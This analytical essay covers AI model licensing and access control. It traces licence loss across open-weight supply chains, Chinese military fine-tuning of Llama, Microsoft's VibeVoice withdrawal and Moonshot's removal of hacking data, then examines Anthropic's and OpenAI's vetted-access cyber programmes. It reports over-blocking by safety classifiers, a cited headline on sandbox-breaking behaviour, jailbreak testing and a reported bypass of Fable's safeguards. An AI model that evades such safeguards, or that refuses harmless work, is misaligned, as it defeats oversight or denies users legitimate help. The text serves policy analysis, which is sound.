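Chae and colleagues consider the objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often inform nobody. They reply that the readers here are technically skilled developers rather than consumers. They accept that too many items could bury the important ones, and their own template runs to several pages. They concede that developers may report selectively, and hope that outside audits and checks by hosting sites would help.

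Developers may be less likely to fill in the heritage section honestly than any other. OpenAI and other companies forbid customers from training competing models on their output, so a developer that has done this would publish evidence against itself by disclosing it. The template lets developers answer "unknown" when asked whether they used synthetic data, and developers with the most to disclose have the most reason to choose that answer.

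## 2024 to 2026: what happens to licence restrictions after download

A licence or model card can only influence people who see it. Anyone who fine-tunes an open-weight model and republishes it, or builds it into an application, decides whether to include the original terms. Researchers have traced these decisions through millions of public files and found that very few applications include the terms of the models they use, and that many fine-tuned models have a different licence from the original, or none. Finding out how often people use the models in ways the original terms forbid is much harder.

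### From Hugging Face to GitHub

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from training datasets through models to finished applications. They collected the records of 1,627,519 models and 364,917 datasets on Hugging Face up to 22 April 2025, but could follow only a small part of these into applications. They searched GitHub for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes", using files in Python, the usual language for AI software.

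A file may name a model only in a comment, without using it, so the researchers used software to analyse each file's structure and look for any of about 11,000 typical commands for running a model. This left 6,999 models in 136,375 GitHub projects. The paper gives the same number of projects before and after the check, so it is unclear how many the check ruled out. The team then scanned each project for licence texts, sorted the licences into categories and compared each project's licences with those of the models it used.

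The comparison covered 362,424 links between a model and an application. The two licences conflicted under the researchers' rules in 128,568 of them (35.5%), nearly always because the application had a permissive licence and the model did not. Licences written specially for AI models, which often restrict use, accounted for about 85% of the conflicts. The table shows how often an application had the same type of licence as its model.

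| Model's licence | Main condition | Applications with the same type |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Keep the notices | 91.9% |
| Copyleft | Release altered versions on the same or compatible terms | 25.3% |
| Non-commercial | No commercial use | 6.7% |
| Share-alike | A weaker form of copyleft | 1.7% |
| Machine-learning | Often, observe a list of prohibited uses and pass it on | 0.4% |

The high figure for permissive licences is weak evidence of compliance. About 91% of all the licences found in the projects were permissive, so developers who never looked at a model's licence would have produced much the same result. Copyleft and non-commercial licences seem to have had some influence, because their figures exceed their shares of all project licences, which were only 6.3% and 0.9%. Machine-learning licences had hardly any influence.

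Some licence terms disappear before a model reaches an application. Only 20.7% of the links from non-commercial datasets led to models with a non-commercial licence. NVIDIA was in this minority, keeping NV-Embed-v2 non-commercial because of its training data.

### What a permissive licence on an application proves

Jewitt and colleagues call their result systemic non-compliance, but the licence conflicts they counted don't show that anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, and many may not be breaches.

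An application's licence covers the code its developer wrote. The weights are usually stored elsewhere, and the program downloads them from Hugging Face when somebody runs it. Suppose a student writes a program that summarises lecture notes with Llama and publishes it on GitHub under the MIT licence. The audit would count this program as a conflict, even though the MIT licence gives other people rights only in the student's code. They still have to get Llama from Hugging Face on Meta's terms, which allow summarising lecture notes.

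Whether a developer must include a model's terms with an application depends on how the licence is worded. Google's licence for Gemma, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, requires developers to give a copy of the licence to "all third party recipients of Gemma or Model Derivatives". This clearly applies to a developer who packages Gemma's weights with an application, but one whose program only refers to Gemma by name has arguably not given the model to anyone.

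Jewitt and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning licences commonly let developers license their application's own code differently, as long as they include the model's terms. Their scan could find such terms in a separate file. It could also record several licences for one project, so a project with both the MIT and Llama licences might have counted once as a conflict and once as a match.

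The problem shows in their preliminary figures for hosted models, where 81.5% of the projects that use a commercial API also have a permissive licence. That licence does not free a project from usage policies such as OpenAI's, because whoever runs the program still needs an account and has to accept the provider's terms.

The 35.5% also depends heavily on the rules for deciding which licences conflict. Jewitt and colleagues wrote their own rules for machine-learning licences. When they applied the European Union's licence-comparison rules to the same links, the rate fell to 3.2%. With the rules from *PeaTMOSS* (2024), an earlier study that linked 2,530 models to 15,129 GitHub projects, it was 1.1%. Those rules were designed for ordinary software and largely ignore licences like Llama's, so they probably miss real conflicts. Still, the wide range shows that the result depends on the researchers'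 legal judgement as well as the developers' behaviour. The researchers estimate that developers could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts by choosing another licence for the application.

The audit is better evidence that information about restrictions gets lost. In more than 12,000 of the links, an application with a permissive licence used a model with a non-commercial one. A company that takes such an application from GitHub and checks only its licence could break the model's terms without knowing it. The audit covers public code, much of which may never become a product, so it doesn't show how many companies have broken a model's terms this way.

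### Licences that change between models

A fine-tuned model is an altered copy of the original weights, so its developer can't argue that it is a separate work, as the developer of a student model could. A developer who fine-tunes Llama and publishes the result under Apache 2.0 is offering permissions that Meta withheld.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* used the labels on Hugging Face to link 1.86 million models into family trees. It compared a model's licence with its parent's in 320,065 cases and found that the two differed in 14.98% of them. The researchers then ranked the 20 most common licences in the order that best matched the direction of the changes. Gemma's licence came first and was most often replaced by Apache 2.0 or MIT. About 84% of all changes followed this order, whereas roughly half would have done so by chance.

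The researchers concluded that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. The trend is not uniform, however. One non-commercial licence comes after Apache 2.0 in the order, which suggests that some developers add restrictions. Adding them isn't necessarily a breach, because Apache 2.0 lets developers put their own terms on their modifications.

*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined 908,449 models with a known parent or descendant and found that 13.2% lacked restrictive terms they should have inherited. Licence information was missing, unknown or inconsistent for 50.6%. The pattern varied with how developers had made the new model.

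| Method | Parents with no licence | New models with no licence | Restrictive licence replaced by a permissive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Compression (quantization) | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |
| Merging several models | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
| Adding an adapter, a small file of extra weights | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |

The last column is a share of all links of each type, including links from permissively licensed models, which have no restrictions to lose. The share must be higher among models that did have restrictions. Han and colleagues suggest that developers who have put money and private data into fine-tuning may believe they have made an independent work they can license as they like. People who publish adapters mostly leave the licence blank.

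Merged models are the hardest to check for licence restrictions. For example, NeuralLLaMa-3-8b-DT-v0.1 lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, more than most companies would trace before using it. One ancestor's licence forbids commercial use, and another's has both non-commercial and share-alike terms.

The same thing happens with medical models. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) reports that HuatuoGPT-o1-8B and its derivative MedReason-8B carry the Apache 2.0 licence, although both descend from Llama 3.1. If the booking-software firm chose MedReason-8B for its patient chatbot and read only the licence on the download page, it would not learn that Meta forbids using Llama 3.1 for the unlicensed practice of medicine.

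Warnings in model cards get lost too. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models have cards marked as automatically generated. A developer can easily publish a fine-tuned model without repeating the original developer's advice against clinical use.

### Permissive licences lose their notices too

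Developers might drop a model's licence terms to avoid them or because they never thought about them. An audit of permissive licences helps to distinguish these explanations, since few developers have a reason to avoid a licence that allows almost every use.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, studied three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and BSD-3-Clause). All three require anyone who redistributes the work to keep the licence text and copyright notice. The researchers started with 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. They excluded models with no likes and GitHub applications with no stars, then kept the models they could link to both a training dataset and a GitHub application. From these, they selected 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application each had one of the three licences.

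Of the 4,077 models in these chains, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face, only seven (1.5%) had both, but 74.2% of the applications on GitHub did. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the design of the two sites. Developers usually add a separate licence file on GitHub but only name the licence in the model card on Hugging Face.

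The team also checked whether applications repeated the copyright notices of the few models that had complete paperwork. Only 121 of 2,104 links (5.75%) passed. The test looked for the same wording, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so it would have missed paraphrases. A program that merely downloads a model when it runs may also have no duty to repeat the notice.

Almost all of these developers omitted the notices, although they had nothing to gain by it. Neglect is therefore a more likely explanation than evasion for most of the restrictions that the 2025 audit found missing. If that is right, software that automatically copied the terms into each new project could restore many of these restrictions, although it would not stop anyone who knowingly breaks them.

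### Chinese military researchers and Llama

Evidence about actual use is much scarcer than evidence about licence files. A study of applications built on uncensored models, which people have altered so that they no longer refuse requests, found that the applications breached the licences of at least 25.5% of the open models they used.

The best-known individual case became public because the users published a paper about it. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported for Reuters on 1 November that six Chinese researchers had built a military chatbot called ChatBIT on a 13-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. The researchers had fine-tuned the model to gather and process intelligence and to answer commanders' questions,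 and they hoped to use it later for strategic planning and training.

Reuters calls the model Llama 2 but gives the release date of the original LLaMA, so it is unclear which the researchers used. Meta prohibited military use of both, so the distinction makes little difference to whether they broke the rules. Reuters found two other similar papers. In one, researchers at a state-owned aircraft manufacturer described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne jamming of enemy electronics. The other covered the use of Llama in police work.

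Meta's director of public policy, Molly Montgomery, told Reuters in 2024 that any use of the company's models by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Meta had little power to enforce that policy because it had no account to close and would have had to persuade a court to act against institutions of the Chinese state. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, said that enforcement of the military ban "remains a challenge".

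The significance of the breach is less clear. The researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice-president of AI research at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean" compared with the data used to train most models. Pineau had an interest in playing down the episode, but the small dataset supports her point. The paper claimed that ChatBIT outperformed some other models but did not explain how the team had measured this, or whether the army had put the model into service.

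Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced an exception to its ban. Nick Clegg, then its president of global affairs, said that US government agencies and contractors working on national security could use Llama. American defence contractors had good reason to wait for permission, because they employ lawyers, have contracts to protect and can be sued in American courts. The Chinese researchers had used Llama without permission, so until Meta made the exception, the ban probably held back the American military more than the Chinese military.

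### VibeVoice

In 2025 Microsoft tried to withdraw VibeVoice, a research release, after people had misused it. The model, which the company published on 25 August, turns a script into up to 90 minutes of realistic conversation between up to four speakers. It is built on one of Alibaba's Qwen language models. *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page, says that the model is for research and development only and advises against commercial or real-world use without further testing.

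The model card went further, according to a copy preserved on Hugging Face's *VibeVoice* page, stating that the release was "not intended or licensed" for cloning a person's voice without recorded consent, passing off generated speech as a genuine recording or changing a voice during a live call. But the card also referred to the MIT licence, which contains none of these prohibitions. Someone who cloned a voice could cite the licence in reply, as a Qwen user could.

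Microsoft had also added technical protections. Every file VibeVoice produced included an inaudible watermark and a spoken statement that AI had generated the audio. But anyone who had downloaded the code could presumably remove the parts that added these.

Ten days after the release, Microsoft deleted the code from GitHub and the larger version of the model from Hugging Face. It said it had found people using VibeVoice "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not say how. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a backup on a site for Python software, preserves the original statement, in which Microsoft said it had disabled the page "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". In the current version, Microsoft says only that it has removed the code. No developer could have made out-of-scope use impossible once other people had copies.

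The person who made the backup had saved the code about two days before Microsoft deleted it, and the models too. By 6 September they were promising software for fine-tuning VibeVoice. In August 2026 people could still download a copy of the larger model from Hugging Face, and Microsoft's own page, *VibeVoice-1.5B*, still offered the weights of the smaller one.

The copy of the larger model kept the original card, including the research-only limit, so people who find it can at least read what Microsoft intended. The copy had only three downloads in a month. The deletion may have put off casual users, but the page credits an earlier copy, and people may have been downloading that one instead.

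### Takedowns and gated downloads

As with the leaked LLaMA weights, removing a model from a website makes it harder to find but does not delete copies people have already downloaded. A takedown is therefore most useful in the first hours after a release, when few people have the files, but developers usually learn of misuse later than that.

A gated download lets the developer act before the user gets the files, by requiring the user to log in, accept the terms and sometimes wait for approval. *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* examined 45 medical models and found that developers mostly used gates where they also restricted use. Only one of the 16 models with a recognised open-source licence was gated, compared with 21 of the other 29. Seven of the eight models with custom terms were gated.

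A gate solves two of the problems that make licences weak. Users can hardly claim that they never saw the terms, and the developer has a record of who accepted them. The booking-software firm would have to accept a ban on clinical use before downloading such a model, whether or not it read the terms.

An access gate only covers the developer's download page. Someone who is granted access can fine-tune the model and publish the new version without a gate, or with a permissive licence, and the next user may never see the original terms. Applicants can also mislead the developer. For example, a member of the group behind ChatBIT could have applied simply as a university researcher.

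### Leaving hacking out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also limit what a model learns before they release it. Every copy then has the same limit, even if someone labels it with a different licence.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training text and from the simulated tasks used to train it, but kept general programming. Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

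Moonshot AI may have had reason not to rely on refusals. When the British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined its previous model, Kimi K3, in 2026, the safeguards did not stop the model from helping with attacks, The Decoder reported. Even if they had, people with the weights could have fine-tuned the refusals away. To add a skill that a model never learned, they would have to train it themselves, which is likely to be expensive for a model with about 3 trillion parameters.

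Moonshot measured the effect of cutting its model's hacking skills by comparing the released model with a similar version trained without the cuts. Each model had to find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
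| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still far better at hacking than Kimi K3. Without the cuts, its score would have risen by about 57 points, and the cuts removed only about a sixth of that gain. A model that is good at programming can probably work out a lot about how to break programs without being taught.

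Moonshot achieved its stated aim on this test, because the full version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released version did not. But a company that promises only not to exceed the best model already available can release a more dangerous one each time a competitor does. OpenAI ran a similar risk in 2019 when it compared each version of GPT-2 with the one before.

Removing the material doesn't seem to have hurt Moonshot much commercially. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of programming agents, just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and a month later the model ranked first among open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

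The company may have had legal reasons for caution too. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of technology that uses AI to generate malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws.

Moonshot's cuts to the model's ability to find software flaws also affect people with good intentions. Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention, but those organisations need that ability. A licence can permit a hospital to test its own network and forbid a criminal to attack it, while a gap in training limits the hospital as well as the criminal.

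Leaving knowledge out of a model is of little use when the permitted and forbidden uses need the same knowledge. For example, the university group that released a medical model for research could not leave out medical knowledge, because the research depended on it.

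## 2026: the strongest models restricted to vetted users

Moonshot AI's cuts to its model's hacking skills affected honest users as well as criminals. Since April 2026, Anthropic had instead kept such skills in its strongest models and limited access to them, first to about 50 organisations it had picked and later to applicants who passed its checks. OpenAI has a similar programme. Vetted access of this kind depends on the developer hosting the model.

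### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations whose software many others depend on. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year.

Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. The model cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. Anthropic called the release, in which large companies were running the model on their own products, a "gated research preview". OpenAI had used "research preview" for ChatGPT, a free chatbot open to anyone.

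The aim was to let these organisations find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The programmer Simon Willison, who expected similar abilities to spread soon, thought the restriction was justified (Willison (2026), *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many of these flaws may still have been open to attack. Anthropic said that checking, reporting and patching flaws now took longer than finding them.

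On the same day, Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

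Anthropic wrote on 2 June that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had yet built safeguards strong and precise enough to offer such a model to everyone. A week later it released one to everyone and described its new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". It had been working on them for months, but the two statements are hard to reconcile.

### One model under two names

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two forms of one model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which didn't have the cybersecurity safeguards.

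| Date in 2026 | Release | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | The public |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1, under an expanded programme | Security professionals who passed Anthropic's checks |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | The public |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Vetted organisations and individuals in cybersecurity, and vetted life scientists |

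Fable's main safeguard is a set of classifiers. When one flags a request, Fable does not answer it. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers instead and the user gets a notice. For Fable 5.2, that model is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Businesses that use the API have to set up this rerouting themselves.

The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which a developer trains a competing model on Claude's answers. Anthropic worries that a copy made this way could have much of Fable's ability without its safeguards.

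Anthropic sets the classifiers to block more than it considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, so somebody who slightly evades the classifiers should get only those requests through. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Claude model, so the classifiers blocked more honest users.

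Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. One of Anthropic's partners sent it single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known techniques, and the model complied with none. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first test.

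The two forms, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, perform almost identically on most work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the difference comes from tasks where the safeguards intervened.

Since August, enterprise customers have also been able to use Mythos through Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner, which runs the model on their software and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers cannot give Mythos instructions, such as asking it to write an attack, and they never see its raw output. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the company is helping security companies build similar products. This arrangement seems a sensible compromise for an organisation that only wants its code repaired, but it doesn't help a professional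 tester who has to prove that an attack works.

### The Cyber Verification Program

Anyone who needs more than this can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which began in April with looser safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced on 6 October that the program would also cover Mythos, with three levels of access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the current rules.

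| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations only | 25 |

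Individuals, such as open-source maintainers or bug bounty hunters, need a paid account and government photo identification, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Organisations supply their registration details and must confirm that they protect their accounts properly. From 15 December, even Defense Access will require phishing-resistant login, and organisations will no longer be able to use long-lived API keys, which a thief could copy.

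Red Team Access requires evidence of the applicant's profession. A company that tests other firms' security can show an accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller company without either needs, among other things, a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. All red teams must also run background checks on their staff. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every applicant for Specialized Access.

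Vetting changes what the classifiers let through, but approved users must still follow Anthropic's ordinary usage policy. Some uses remain forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data.

OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications focused on the product a developer wanted to launch. Anthropic vets the users first, then reviews any product they want to sell. Approval normally covers only work on an organisation's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission for each service it offers to clients, and it may not yet offer a product in which customers give the model their own instructions.

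Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

### Access for biologists

The Life Sciences Verification Program is for researchers whose work Fable's biology safeguards block. When Anthropic first described its plans for biology in June, it intended to start with a small number of researchers from organisations doing basic science or developing treatments. They would get the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

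Likewise, the ordinary biology safeguards still apply to a bank's security team that has passed the cybersecurity checks. This is clearly better than having a single category of trusted customer, because Anthropic cannot judge from someone's ability to defend a network whether they should get help with biological viruses.

Anthropic has strong reasons to be careful about biology. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's tests found Fable 5 could give "significant uplift" to somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Yet legitimate work can look very similar. For example, a scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop.

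### Thirty days of records

By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from Fable and Mythos for 30 days, even when a business uses the models through another company's cloud. Many attacks are visible only across a series of requests, and a provider that deletes each request immediately cannot review the earlier ones. Anthropic says it won't train models on this data, logs every time an employee views it, and deletes it after 30 days "in almost all cases".

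This is a considerable demand on a security team, because the records could include unpublished flaws in a bank's software, which anyone who stole the records could use to break in. Some customers already had agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing, and those who qualify can keep these agreements for now. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would keep the records on the customer's infrastructure, where software would monitor them.

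The rule can be awkward to apply, as on the cloud service Amazon Bedrock. The programme normally requires that Anthropic's staff can review requests flagged by software, but Bedrock does not yet allow this. Until the new system is ready, only organisations exempt from data retention, which are the least monitored of the vetted users, can use the programme there.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

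OpenAI's programme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. On 30 April 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic started its verification programme, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security website AppSec Santa (2026). According to a TechCrunch headline quoted by the site, OpenAI did so after "dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos".

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners had unrestricted access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Like Anthropic, OpenAI gives the public a model with safeguards and approved users a model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI gives its version for specialists a separate "Cyber" name, whereas Anthropic's programme covers its Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos.

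The same AppSec Santa article reports that its author, a security researcher, was blocked by Claude in the morning and approved by Anthropic that afternoon. A check that takes a few hours is convenient for an honest researcher, but it probably can't establish much more than a person's identity and line of work.

### The Mythos access incident and the June export controls

People outside Project Glasswing reportedly used Mythos Preview from launch day through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had vetted its partners, but each partner had its own staff and suppliers. Meta had a similar problem with LLaMA, but the provider of a hosted model can at least cut off unauthorised access.

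On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a report that researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had to keep the models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

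Three days later, about 100 security professionals published a letter asking the government to reverse its decision. The signatories included Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, and Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security. They argued that the government had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a risk to justify it (Stan, 2026, *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*). Anthropic also considered the bypass minor.

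The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day. The controls ended 18 days after the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore access for the remaining Glasswing partners, both American and foreign.

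Anthropic had divided its users by purpose and trustworthiness, not by nationality as the order did. The verification programmes would reveal only some users' nationalities. An individual applicant may show a passport, but an organisation is approved as a whole and its administrators decide which employees get access. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that controls of this kind could also cover foreign employees who reach a model indirectly, through a company's internal tools or software that sends requests automatically. Fable is open to the public, so the programmes do not check most of its users.

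The government and the company also had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could discover it. A bypass that only produced what weaker models already offer would score low on the first criterion. The proposal doesn't bind the government, which could still act on its own judgement.

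Anthropic also trained a new classifier to stop the reported bypass. Anthropic said CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, had tested the old and new safeguards and found both very strong. But after Fable's users got the model back, the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming than before.

### Customers approved by the government

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also began as a restricted model in 2026, available only to customers that the US government had approved. The company objected to the arrangement and later released the model generally.

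A company that chooses its own customers can publish its criteria and change them as it learns. If the government must approve customers, applicants may have to satisfy officials who consider trade or foreign policy as well as safety. But a government answers to voters and courts, and may know about threats that a company does not. Applicants for Anthropic's highest level of access need approval from both the company and the government.

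### Blocked work

In June Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards rerouted requests in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate varied widely between users. Somebody writing a novel might never trigger the classifiers, but at launch Anthropic rerouted almost all biology questions, including harmless ones. Constantin quotes one observer's remark that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that the rerouting became a running joke.

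For example, if the booking-software firm had built its chatbot for patients on Fable 5 in June and set up the rerouting, Opus 4.8 would have answered most of the medical questions. Patients would have relied on a different model from the one the firm had paid for and tested.

In August Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier. Rerouted biology requests fell by about 85%, and questions about symptoms and laboratory results got through far more often. The safeguards still covered work with obvious dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology.

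Fable 5.2 reduced blocks further. In early tests it had about 55% fewer than Fable 5.1, with drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says, more than half of the earlier blocks were unnecessary. The percentages don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes. To show that, Anthropic would have to publish what users were trying to do.

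Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Testers can apply for Red Team Access but may have to wait more than two weeks. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers will sometimes block work that their access level permits.

### Choosing who may defend themselves

Defenders that Anthropic refuses have to protect themselves with weaker tools. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed reasons for refusing an organisation. Some concerned the applicant's conduct, such as work unrelated to defence or an identity that Anthropic could not confirm. Regardless of conduct, Anthropic also considered whether a country's laws might force an organisation to hand over its access, and it was more cautious about organisations that mainly served armies, intelligence agencies or the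 police.

These concerns are reasonable, since Anthropic cannot supervise what happens after a state takes over an account. But institutions are likely to get less help the more their own government threatens them. A hospital under an intrusive government faces the same criminals as a hospital elsewhere, and it can't change the law to qualify.

Project Glasswing's first members were mostly very large companies. Anthropic had a good argument for starting with them, because one repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update. A small clinic might gain more from such repairs than from access to Mythos, which it may not have the staff to use. The argument is weaker for software an organisation wrote for its own use, since no outside company will repair it.

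Anthropic also has commercial interests in these decisions. It sells Claude Security, and it decides which security firms may offer services based on Mythos. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products themselves and had access to Mythos six months before smaller competitors could apply. This is a problem even without favouritism, because a firm that Anthropic turns down has to compete with firms that it accepted.

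None of this makes unrestricted release the better choice. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the dilemma that the same tools help both attackers and defenders. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, the smallest defenders would have had it immediately, but so would criminals, and those defenders are usually the slowest to repair their systems. The stronger objection to restricted access concerns who decides which applicants receive it. Independent reviewers, like those researchers have requested for studies of hosted models, could hear complaints from refused applicants without opening the model to everyone.

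### How much time the restriction buys

Restricting a model is useful until attackers have something comparable. Open-weight models matter most here because attackers can use them without being vetted. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that these models were 6-7 months behind in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, 2026).

Mythos Preview launched on 7 April, so a period of six to seven months from launch ended between 7 October and 7 November. Defenders who got access later had less time for repairs.

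| Defenders | First access to a Mythos model | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| First Glasswing partners | 7 April | 6 to 7 months |
| The next 150 organisations | From 2 June | About 4 to 5 months |
| Enterprise customers using Claude Security | 21 August | About 6 to 11 weeks |
| Applicants for Defense Access | From 6 October | A day to a month |

This calculation is rough because Epoch AI's figure describes open-weight models in general, and an unusually strong model like Mythos Preview could take longer to match. The later groups also received newer versions, which attackers will have to wait longer for. But the small organisations at the bottom of the table got very little of the head start on the original model. Some had been able to use Opus or Sonnet with fewer safeguards since the spring.

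On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027), and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. This is a little later than the dates based on Epoch AI's estimate, but Anthropic was predicting when many companies would catch up, and an attacker needs only one company's model.

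The first suitable open-weight model may also come from a developer that tries to limit the danger, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, within the period when a match for Mythos Preview would be expected based on Epoch AI's estimate, but the date alone doesn't establish that the two models are equal.

The delay in open-weight models also puts defenders who are refused access at a disadvantage. An organisation that Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model and search its own software for vulnerabilities, but its tools will be about half a year behind the best. If the gap closed, refusal would matter less to these defenders, but the restriction would also do less to slow attackers.

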